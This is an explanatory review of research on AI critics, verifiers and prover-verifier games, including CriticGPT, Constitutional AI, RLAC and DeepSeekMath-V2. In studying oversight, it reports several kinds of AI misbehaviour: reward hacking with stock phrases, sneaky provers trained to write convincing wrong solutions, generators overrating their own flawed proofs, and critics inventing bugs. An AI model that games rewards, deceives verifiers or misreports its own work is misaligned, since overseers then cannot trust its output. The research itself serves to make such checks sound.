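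A second reward, such as VARL's verifier, makes the most fundamental difference because it lets a model become more accurate than the examples it imitates. Training two models against each other is still unstable with this reward, and Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

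## What is gained when the critic states its objections in words?

A discriminator scores a whole answer with a single number. A critic that states its objections in words can also point to the faulty part, explain what is wrong with it, and make a claim that others can check.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". Its program tested whether the file's path starts with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT, OpenAI's GPT-4-based critic, quoted that line and objected that users could get around the test with a similarly named directory. Anyone can check this objection with the path "/safedir2/secret.txt", which also starts with "/safedir", so the program would open a file that it should refuse. A programmer given only a score of 0.3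 for the same program would have had no specific claim to test.

Essays and research reports have no such decisive test, but a score for them leaves out much the same information. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a score can rank two drafts but does not show which aspect of a draft failed or what edit would help.

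For training, the main benefit of a written objection is that it makes a claim that can be checked. Confirming a reported bug is usually easier than finding it, and much easier than establishing that a whole program is correct. A written objection can therefore replace a question nobody can answer reliably with one that a person or a program can answer.

### Helping people find faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One text was a story about a king called Steve, set in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game. The models learned from human-written critiques by ordinary likelihood training, with no reward and no opponent.

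People then searched summaries for faults, either unaided or with up to eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50 per cent more faults in roughly the same time. To test whether people were simply accepting bad suggestions, the study included some deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers had recorded the flaw they planted. People found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without it. The share of their other objections that the writers judged valid hardly changed (71 per cent with help, 73 without).

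The critiques lowered people's average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This matters for RLHF because training may reward faults that people overlook.

### Faults that a model detects but does not state

The same models could also give a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer had any flaws. Saunders and colleagues call this discrimination, although it involves no real samples. They compared it with critique by using each to choose between two answers to the same question:

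- In one version, the model's yes-or-no judgement picks the answer less likely to be flawed.
- In the other, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how serious each valid objection is, and the answer with the less serious fault wins.

If a model's yes-or-no judgements pick better answers than its written critiques do, the model is detecting faults that it does not put into words. This happened with summaries and a kind of logic puzzle, while the critiques picked better answers to addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries did not shrink as models grew, which is discouraging if we hope that larger models will explain everything they detect.

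Part of the gap may come from something other than unstated faults. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, without detecting any particular mistake. Critics can also find faults that a yes-or-no judgement misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether somebody had inserted a bug into a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 per cent of the time.

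### Constitutional AI

A model can also criticise its own answers and learn from the corrections. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this to make Anthropic's models less harmful without any human labels for harm. The first stage works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. Asked for help with getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
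2. The same model receives an instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, this time advising against the idea. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, each time with an instruction drawn at random from 16 principles, the "constitution".
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

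The second stage is RLHF, but a language model judges harm instead of people. The model from step 4 writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. The reward model learns from about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human choices about helpfulness.

Human evaluators found the resulting model less harmful than an equally helpful model trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because the evaluators were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also led to reward hacking, in which the model included stock phrases such as "you are valued and cared for" in its answers to most harmful prompts.

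The written critiques contributed little to this result. When Bai and colleagues skipped step 2 and asked directly for a rewritten answer, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. In the second stage, the generator receives only a score. Constitutional AI is therefore better evidence that AI-generated preferences help train a generator than that written objections do.

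Saunders and colleagues found something similar with summaries. Revising in response to a critique beat revising without one only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. Writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Imitating human critiques limits a critic to the kinds of objection that people write. CriticGPT learned by reinforcement learning instead, which requires somebody to judge critiques. That is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the program, so McAleese and colleagues had people put the faults in:

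1. A contractor edits a bug into a program that ChatGPT wrote. In one case the program was supposed to create several separate lists, and the edit made it create several references to one list, so changing one changed them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also run an existing critic on the program and, if it catches the bug in all three attempts, make the bug subtler.
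3. The contractor compares four critiques of the edited program, three from models and one made from their own description. They rate whether each one catches the planted bug, misses other serious problems, includes trivial complaints or reports problems that don't exist, and then rank all four.
4. The rankings train a reward model, and PPO trains the critic against it.

The planted bug is an outside check on the critic. Contractors agreed far more often about whether a critique had caught the bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse in automated tests, probably because the less consistent rankings produced a poorer reward model.

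### Bugs found and bugs invented

A critic can catch more bugs by listing more possible ones, but a longer list is also more likely to include bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

They controlled this trade with a search. Each comment in a critique is attached to a quoted piece of the program. The search forces the critic to begin a quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation in each of those two and samples four continuations again. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

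$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted pieces}$$

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With $\lambda = 0.3$ they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. The developers can therefore choose between caution and thoroughness by changing $\lambda$, without retraining the critic.

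The main test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier reviewer had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The human critics typically had five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. On planted bugs, which were closer to the training data, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques over 80 per cent of the time.

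When people started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, contractors preferred the result to an unassisted person's critique 60 per cent of the time. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques but more than those of unassisted people, so the editors removed only some of the false objections. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing an invented bug.

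CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6 per cent. CriticGPT had selected the answers reviewed with critiques, so the difference reflects that selection as well as how much the critiques helped reviewers.

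Critiques did not significantly help people decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was given too little computation, because they sampled many solutions to find a correct one but only one critique of each. They also did not test whether a generator trained on labels from people assisted by the critic writes better code, which was the purpose of the project.

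### Why a working reviewer keeps quiet

By late 2025 OpenAI had a much more capable code reviewer in everyday use. CriticGPT saw only a short program, but the new reviewer can read the whole codebase that a change belongs to and run code to test a suspicion. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving GPT-5 this access made it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

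They deliberately accepted lower recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports, in return for higher precision, the share of its reports that are right. Developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and then it catches nothing. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

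Suppose a missed bug would take up 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with an 80 per cent chance of being right saves 48 − 5 − 3 = 40 minutes on average. At 20 per cent, the average is 12 − 5 − 12 = −5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out, even though one in five such comments would identify a real bug.

When a critic's job is to train a generator, no developer reads its objections, so OpenAI lets its training checks be over-sensitive to catch as many mistakes as possible. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. But a generator that learns to satisfy over-sensitive checks can become too cautious. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the reviewer as a separate task.

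In October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors altered their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. It commented on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Of those comments, 46 per cent led to the code being altered, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on changes written by people. These figures show that developers found many comments worth acting on, but they do not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

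Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may miss the same errors. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates for human and AI code as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's output, but they say they have no clean way to measure this. In a test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's computation reduced its performance more on the model's code than on human code.

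### A critic that has to be right

Unlike CriticGPT and the code reviewer, the critic in *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) competes with a generator during training, and an outside validator decides each round. For instance, the generator writes a biography, and the critic names the claim most likely to be false. The validator then looks the claim up. The critic wins if the claim is false, and the generator wins if it is true.

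The idea follows from a strict definition of success, in which an output is good only if it passes every possible check. It then passes all of them exactly when it passes the one it is most likely to fail. If $R(s,a,c)$ is 1 when output $a$ for instruction $s$ passes check $c$ and 0 when it fails, the two models play the minimax game

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

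An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts. If three are false, checking one at random exposes an error 10 per cent of the time, and checking them all takes 30 look-ups. A perfect critic would point to a false fact, so a single look-up would expose an error. The drawback is that a biography with one error gets no more reward than a biography with ten, if the critic finds an error in both.

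For each person, the generator writes ten biographies and the critic makes four objections to each biography. The generator is then trained to prefer biographies that passed the checks over those that failed, and the critic to prefer objections that the validator confirmed. Both are trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a loss of the same form as SPIN's.

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter generator, tested on biographies of 50 people. In the second row, a fixed reward model scored each biography. In the third, a program extracted and checked every fact.

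| Training method | Correct facts per biography | False facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did only slightly better than checking every fact, but it needed less than a fifth as many checks. On texts about medical conditions, with a smaller generator, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 0.909 to 0.955, while checking every fact gave 0.945.

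For programs, the critic's objection is an input that it predicts the program will mishandle. Nobody can try every possible input, so choosing well matters more here. The training problems had no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had a language model write some and kept those that passed the existing tests. The validator runs the critic's input through both the program and a reference solution, and counts a different result as a bug.

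Training changed which tests the critic proposed. One generated program was supposed to enlarge a drawing but erased it instead. The untrained critic proposed testing it on an empty canvas, where the bug would not show, while the trained critic proposed enlarging a filled canvas, which exposes the bug immediately.

The generator improved only modestly. RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over nine programming scores from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for reinforcement learning on the ready-made tests. But RLAC used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

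### Freezing the critic, and breaking the validator

Wu and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with a 4-billion-parameter generator. In one run they stopped training the critic, and in another they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones.

| Version | Correct facts per biography | False facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Adapting critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
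| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

The generator trained against the adapting critic added correct facts and removed false ones. The generator trained against the frozen critic ended with a slightly higher share of correct facts, but it did so by writing less, and it stated fewer correct facts than before training. The frozen critic also soon became easy to evade. The share of its objections that were wrong rose quickly to about 0.81, while the adapting critic's rose slowly to about 0.6.

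The programming experiment had the same result. At first, 42.3 per cent of the frozen critic's test inputs exposed a real bug, but three rounds later only 33.9 per cent did. The adapting critic stayed above 39 per cent. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the generator's score rose from 91.5 per cent to 92.1 with the frozen critic and 93.3 with the adapting one. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference between the final scores is two problems. The evidence that a frozen critic becomes less effective is stronger than the evidence that this makes the finished generator worse at programming.

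With random verdicts, the biographies were slightly less accurate after training than before. An adapting critic cannot make up for a validator that carries no information. It can apparently work with an imperfect one, since RLAC improved the programs despite errors in the tests used to select the reference solutions.

### Does a critic paid to find faults invent them?

A critic rewarded for objecting has an incentive to object to everything. RLAC removes most of that incentive because a false objection earns the critic nothing and the generator wins the round. The critic must name a fault even in a biography with no errors, but it then loses. It could still cheat by citing a false statement that the biography doesn't contain, which the validator would correctly judge false. The validator therefore first checks that the statement appears in the sentence the critic cited.

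CriticGPT is less protected against invented bugs because its reward model only predicts how contractors would judge a critique, and a convincing invented bug may fool both the contractors and the reward model. For mathematical proof checkers, developers have addressed this by training another model to confirm that reported faults are real.

The difficulty is greatest where no program or reference work can check the critic's objection. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tried RLAC on questions about people's feelings, humour, intentions and preferences, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the validator. Scores rose by 1.5, 2.3 and 10.6 points on three tests and fell by 1.2 points on a fourth, about humour.

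Their own method compares answers instead of attacking one at a time. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, pointing out that the speaker smiled does little to distinguish them, because people smile in both cases. The method lists evidence that would favour sarcasm over praise, such as a tone that contradicts the words, and evidence that would favour the reverse. The frozen model then checks which evidence is present. An answer's score is the share of the evidence for it that is present minus the share of the evidence against it that is present. If three of four signs of sarcasm are present and one of four signs of praise, sarcasm scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and praise scores −0.5. With the same kind of validator, the gains on the four tests were 3.2, 6.1, 6.4 and 30.7 points, so how the critic frames an objection matters as well as what checks it.

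Training can also reward a critique for what happens when the generator follows it. Kim and colleagues have the critic write several critiques of one draft, and the generator revises the draft once for each. A language model acting as judge then scores each critique from 1 to 10, based on whether the weakness was real, whether the generator acted on the objection, and whether that aspect of the text improved. An invented fault should score badly even if the revision is better, provided that the judge can recognise the fault as invented, which is a separate problem. An 8-billion-parameter generator trained together with such a critic improved from 72.3 to 76.7 on a writing test, a larger gain than with a critic that stopped adapting.

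The comparisons also show that how good a critique looks is a poor guide to how much it will improve a revision. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the same generator's revisions hardly improved. Giving the same critiques to a larger generator improved the revisions substantially.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewards the critic only for how a task turns out, so the critique itself is never judged. The critic advises a frozen model in the middle of the task. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of a model of the same size by 25 points. Inventing faults raises the critic's reward only if it helps the model succeed. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic can learn to write out the complete solution for the other model to copy.

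## Can a solver and the model that checks it be trained together?

When RLAC's critic disputed a fact in a biography, a validator that neither model controlled decided whether the fact was correct. Such a validator is harder to find for much of mathematics. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, but wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer, and a proof may have no final answer to compare. In those cases the checker also has to be a model, and it has to be trained. It could learn from the solver's mistakes, as a discriminator learns from a generator's fakes, but the solver might also learn which mistakes the checker misses.

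### Why the verifier should move first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the set-up of *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* from complexity theory. They paired a powerful but untrusted generator, called the prover, with a trusted verifier that can't work out the answer alone. For a yes-or-no question, the verifier's loss is low when it answers correctly, while the prover's loss is low whenever the verifier answers yes. The two models therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no.

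A good verifier has two properties:

- **Completeness:** when the true answer is yes, some prover can convince it.
- **Soundness:** when the true answer is no, no prover can convince it.

A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover moves first and the answer to half of the questions is yes. If the prover commits to informative messages, the verifier learns to read them, and might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false. The prover's loss is minus the log of the probability given to "yes", which averages 2.31. If the prover commits to messages that carry no information, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is only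 0.69. A prover that moves first therefore minimizes its loss by sending uninformative messages.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to a rule such as "answer yes only if the prover points to a blue plus sign". The prover's best response is to point to a blue plus sign if there is one. If there isn't, nothing it does will get a yes. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound, as long as the verifier commits before it sees the question. Otherwise it could commit to the right answer for that question and ignore the prover. If both players choose at the same time, a good protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

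Their main experiment used plus signs of this kind, hidden in a grid of 10 by 10 coloured cells. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. When there was no plus sign of the right colour, the prover learned to send the verifier to the most similar patch, and the verifier learned to reject it. To test soundness, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. Every claim the verifier accepted was still true. When an optimiser adjusted the messages directly, 99 per cent of the accepted claims were true. The same attacks completely fooled a verifier that had trained with a prover that was always helpful.

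### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family. The models solved school word problems with known answers, and the verifier judged whole solutions. The training problems included about 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated, and the prover and verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round has three steps:

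1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, with the same kind of loss as an RLHF reward model. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover trains against this verifier with PPO. An instruction in the prompt gives it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write solutions that are convincing and right, and in the sneaky role solutions that are convincing and wrong.
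3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round. Both models then start again from their original parameters, so only the examples carry over.

The verifier commits first, and the prover responds. Known answers determine whether a solution is right, so training both models relies on an outside check.

The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above its batch's average. If the score is 0.8 above average, a helpful prover earns +0.8 for a right solution and −0.8 for a wrong one, and a sneaky prover earns the reverse. Any solution that scores below average earns −1. This looks odd, because a helpful prover is penalized more for a right solution that scores below average than for a wrong one that scores slightly above it.

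Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the work. A very small classifier could easily tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout that training. With the reward that put conviction first, the classifier could tell them apart in the early rounds but was close to chance by the last.

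The sneaky prover's mistakes became smaller over the rounds. An early solution to a problem about lemonade included speculation about fate and the seller's relatives. In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution was orderly and clear, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 and so concluded that they should buy four gallons and pay $100 each.

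The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers either only in the sneaky role or rewarded only for convincing the verifier, and counted how many updates the provers needed to succeed. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 updates against a verifier pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier pretrained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. These results show growing robustness but fall well short of establishing soundness, because the attacks cover only a few of the ways a prover could cheat.

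### Can people check the solutions too?

A small verifier is useful mainly as a stand-in for a person with limited time. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether it is a good stand-in by giving contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people in the main study.

For comparison, another prover was trained only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, although it was never trained on human opinions about clarity. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the starting model's, even though the prover solved many more problems.

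The evidence is weaker that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their results. In the same pilot, a version without roles, in which the prover only maximised the verifier's score, did not clearly help people.

The prover from the game wrote clearer solutions but was less accurate. It solved about 60 per cent of the test problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved about 80 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They add that the true loss may be smaller, because their prover had to use the same text both to find the answer and to explain it.

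### Why an equal verifier failed

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one prover gave a man's age in dollars. The game also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions ended up accurate but hard to follow, much as if it had been trained for correctness alone.

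In self-play, evenly matched players are an advantage because they keep results uncertain, and the rules still decide who won. A verifier, however, has to withstand a prover trained to exploit its weaknesses, and a prover of the same size and kind can more easily predict which errors the verifier will miss. Kirchner and colleagues favour this explanation, though they can't rule out that other training settings would have made the equal pair work. Go programs have a similar problem. KataGo's games against itself did not expose its weakness with ring-shaped groups.

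The verifier must be weaker than the prover but still strong enough to follow the argument. This size requirement suits making a strong model's work clear to a weaker reader better than it suits checking the most capable model available.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it.

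The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. In the faithful role, being convincing raises the translator's reward when the solver is right and lowers it when the solver is wrong, so the translator isn't encouraged to make errors look good.

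This changes the definition of completeness. In the earlier game, the prover had to solve every problem and convince the verifier. Here the verifier only has to accept the translation when the answer is right, so a system can be perfectly checkable and still get many problems wrong.

The accuracies on 1,024 school problems were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
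| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This follows fairly directly from the design, since a translator can keep the solver's accuracy by copying the last line of the solution. It is harder to establish whether the new text is easier to check. Kim and Lee report that it became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more updates to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But they did not test the text on people, and human tests were the most persuasive part of the earlier work.

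The single prover's 22.3 per cent is also a much larger loss than Kirchner and colleagues found. Kim and Lee used old and fairly small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion for the verifier. They mention that the loss might also have occurred because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. A prover that could reason first might lose less accuracy, even without a separate translator.

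### Checking proofs without a final answer

Prover-verifier games on school problems use known answers to label the solutions. Olympiad problems often ask for a proof, so somebody has to read the whole argument to judge it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and to check them.

They collected 17,503 problems from competitions and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof, list its faults and give a score $s'$. If the experts' score was $s$, its reward was

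$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

provided that the analysis followed the required format. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof worth 0.5 therefore earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 to a worthless proof earns nothing.

This reward does not depend on which faults the verifier lists. If a proof deserves a score of 0 because its third step is wrong, the verifier earns the full reward even if it gives a 0 and lists a fault in the second step, which is correct. CriticGPT similarly tended to report bugs that did not exist. An invented fault is worse than no comment for a generator that uses the list to revise its proof.

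Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the verifier's score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The verifier's reward became the product of its format reward, its score reward and the meta-verifier's rating $R_{\text{meta}}$. If the verifier gives the right score but the meta-verifier rates its analysis at 0.5, the verifier now earns 0.5 instead of 1.

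After this training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses on new proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates more highly. This is good evidence that it invents fewer faults only to the extent that the meta-verifier agrees with mathematicians.

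### Paying the generator to admit its faults

The generator starts as a copy of the verifier and then learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct, even if the separate verifier easily found a flaw. They changed the reward so that an honest assessment pays:

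$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the generator gave itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the reasons it gave. An answer in the wrong format earns 0. The table gives the reward for six cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, worthless | 0 | up to 0.24 |
| 0, worthless | 1 | 0 |
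| 0.5, small errors | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 0.5, small errors | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 1, complete | 1 | 0.76 to 1 |
| 1, complete | 0 | 0.76 |

A generator that can't solve a problem gets the most reward by admitting it. But the reward for honesty alone is at most 0.24, so the generator gains most by finding and fixing the error before it finishes. Raising a proof's score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.38 to the reward if the generator assesses the proof accurately in both cases.

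However, the reward measures honesty against the verifier's judgment, so the incentive to be honest depends on how well the verifier finds errors. Suppose the generator detects a fatal flaw in its proof, but the verifier misses it and gives the proof a score of 1. A generator that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that doesn't report it can earn 1.

### More checks instead of more experts

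As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, and expert labels for the verifier become slower to produce. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checks:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions on whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis reports a fault that survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are left out.

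This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. The procedure uses extra computation to produce labels that a single check could not, so the verifier can still judge the generator's work as it improves. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure supplied all the new labels. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. Still, if every analysis misses a fault, the faulty work gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns from that error.

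In DeepSeekMath-V2, the same weights eventually both write and check the proofs, making it an equal pair of the kind that failed in the school-mathematics game. Several differences could explain why it succeeded. Its verifier began with expert labels, reasons at length before giving a score, and can check a proof dozens of times, and its generator has no sneaky role. Nobody trained a prover specifically to fool the finished verifier, so the system's success is weak evidence of soundness against an opponent.

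Finding errors is the hard part for other learned verifiers as well. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that strong and weak models accept correct proofs about equally often but differ greatly in how many flawed ones they catch. Taking the majority verdict of several checks hardly helped. If one check finds a flaw 30 per cent of the time, a majority of nine checks finds it about 10 per cent of the time. At least one of the nine finds it 96 per cent of the time, so their method rejects a proof if any check reports an error.

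The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller parts, and stops at the first error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66 to 82 per cent, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92 to 85 per cent.

In some of those apparent mistakes, the human graders were wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human graders had passed. Nine contained serious errors that the graders had missed, nine had small errors, and GPT-5's objection was nonsense in only two. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such objections were nonsense. A rule that trusts any single objection therefore suits strong verifiers, while a weaker verifier needs something like the meta-verifier to filter its objections.

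### What the competition scores measured

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It pairs the best proofs with analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and uses each pair to write an improved proof. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, up to 16 times. Huang and colleagues estimate that one problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad can take thousands of calls to the model.

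Experts graded some of the results, while others depend on the verifier that was part of the training.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier, majority of 8 checks |
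| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Proofs improved over up to 8 attempts | Its own verifier, majority of 32 checks |

The expert grades show that proofs chosen by the model's own checks could satisfy a human reader, and the two olympiad results were at gold-medal level. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with the verifier that did the grading and the other two models had not. The majority vote also gives little protection against flaws that each check usually misses.

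The expert-graded results show that the whole system works, but they do not separate the effect of joint training from that of the search, because Shao and colleagues did not enter a generator trained against a frozen verifier in the same competitions.

### Scoring the reasoning in slices

A direct comparison between a frozen and a developing checker comes from Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. Their generator, called the reasoner, solves mathematics problems with known answers. A program cuts its reasoning into slices of around 320 tokens, and a second language model judges each slice sound or unsound. The reasoner's reward is

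$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{\text{number of sound slices}}{\text{number of slices}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. If two solutions are both wrong but have 8 and 3 sound slices out of 10, they earn 0.8 and 0.3. RLVR would give both 0.

Short slices are easier to judge than a whole solution of several thousand tokens. One slice from the reasoner contained the claim that every multiple of 4 is the difference of the squares of two positive whole numbers. The second model marked the slice unsound and correctly gave 4 as a counterexample. The only way to write 4 as a difference of two whole-number squares is 2² − 0², and 0 is not positive.

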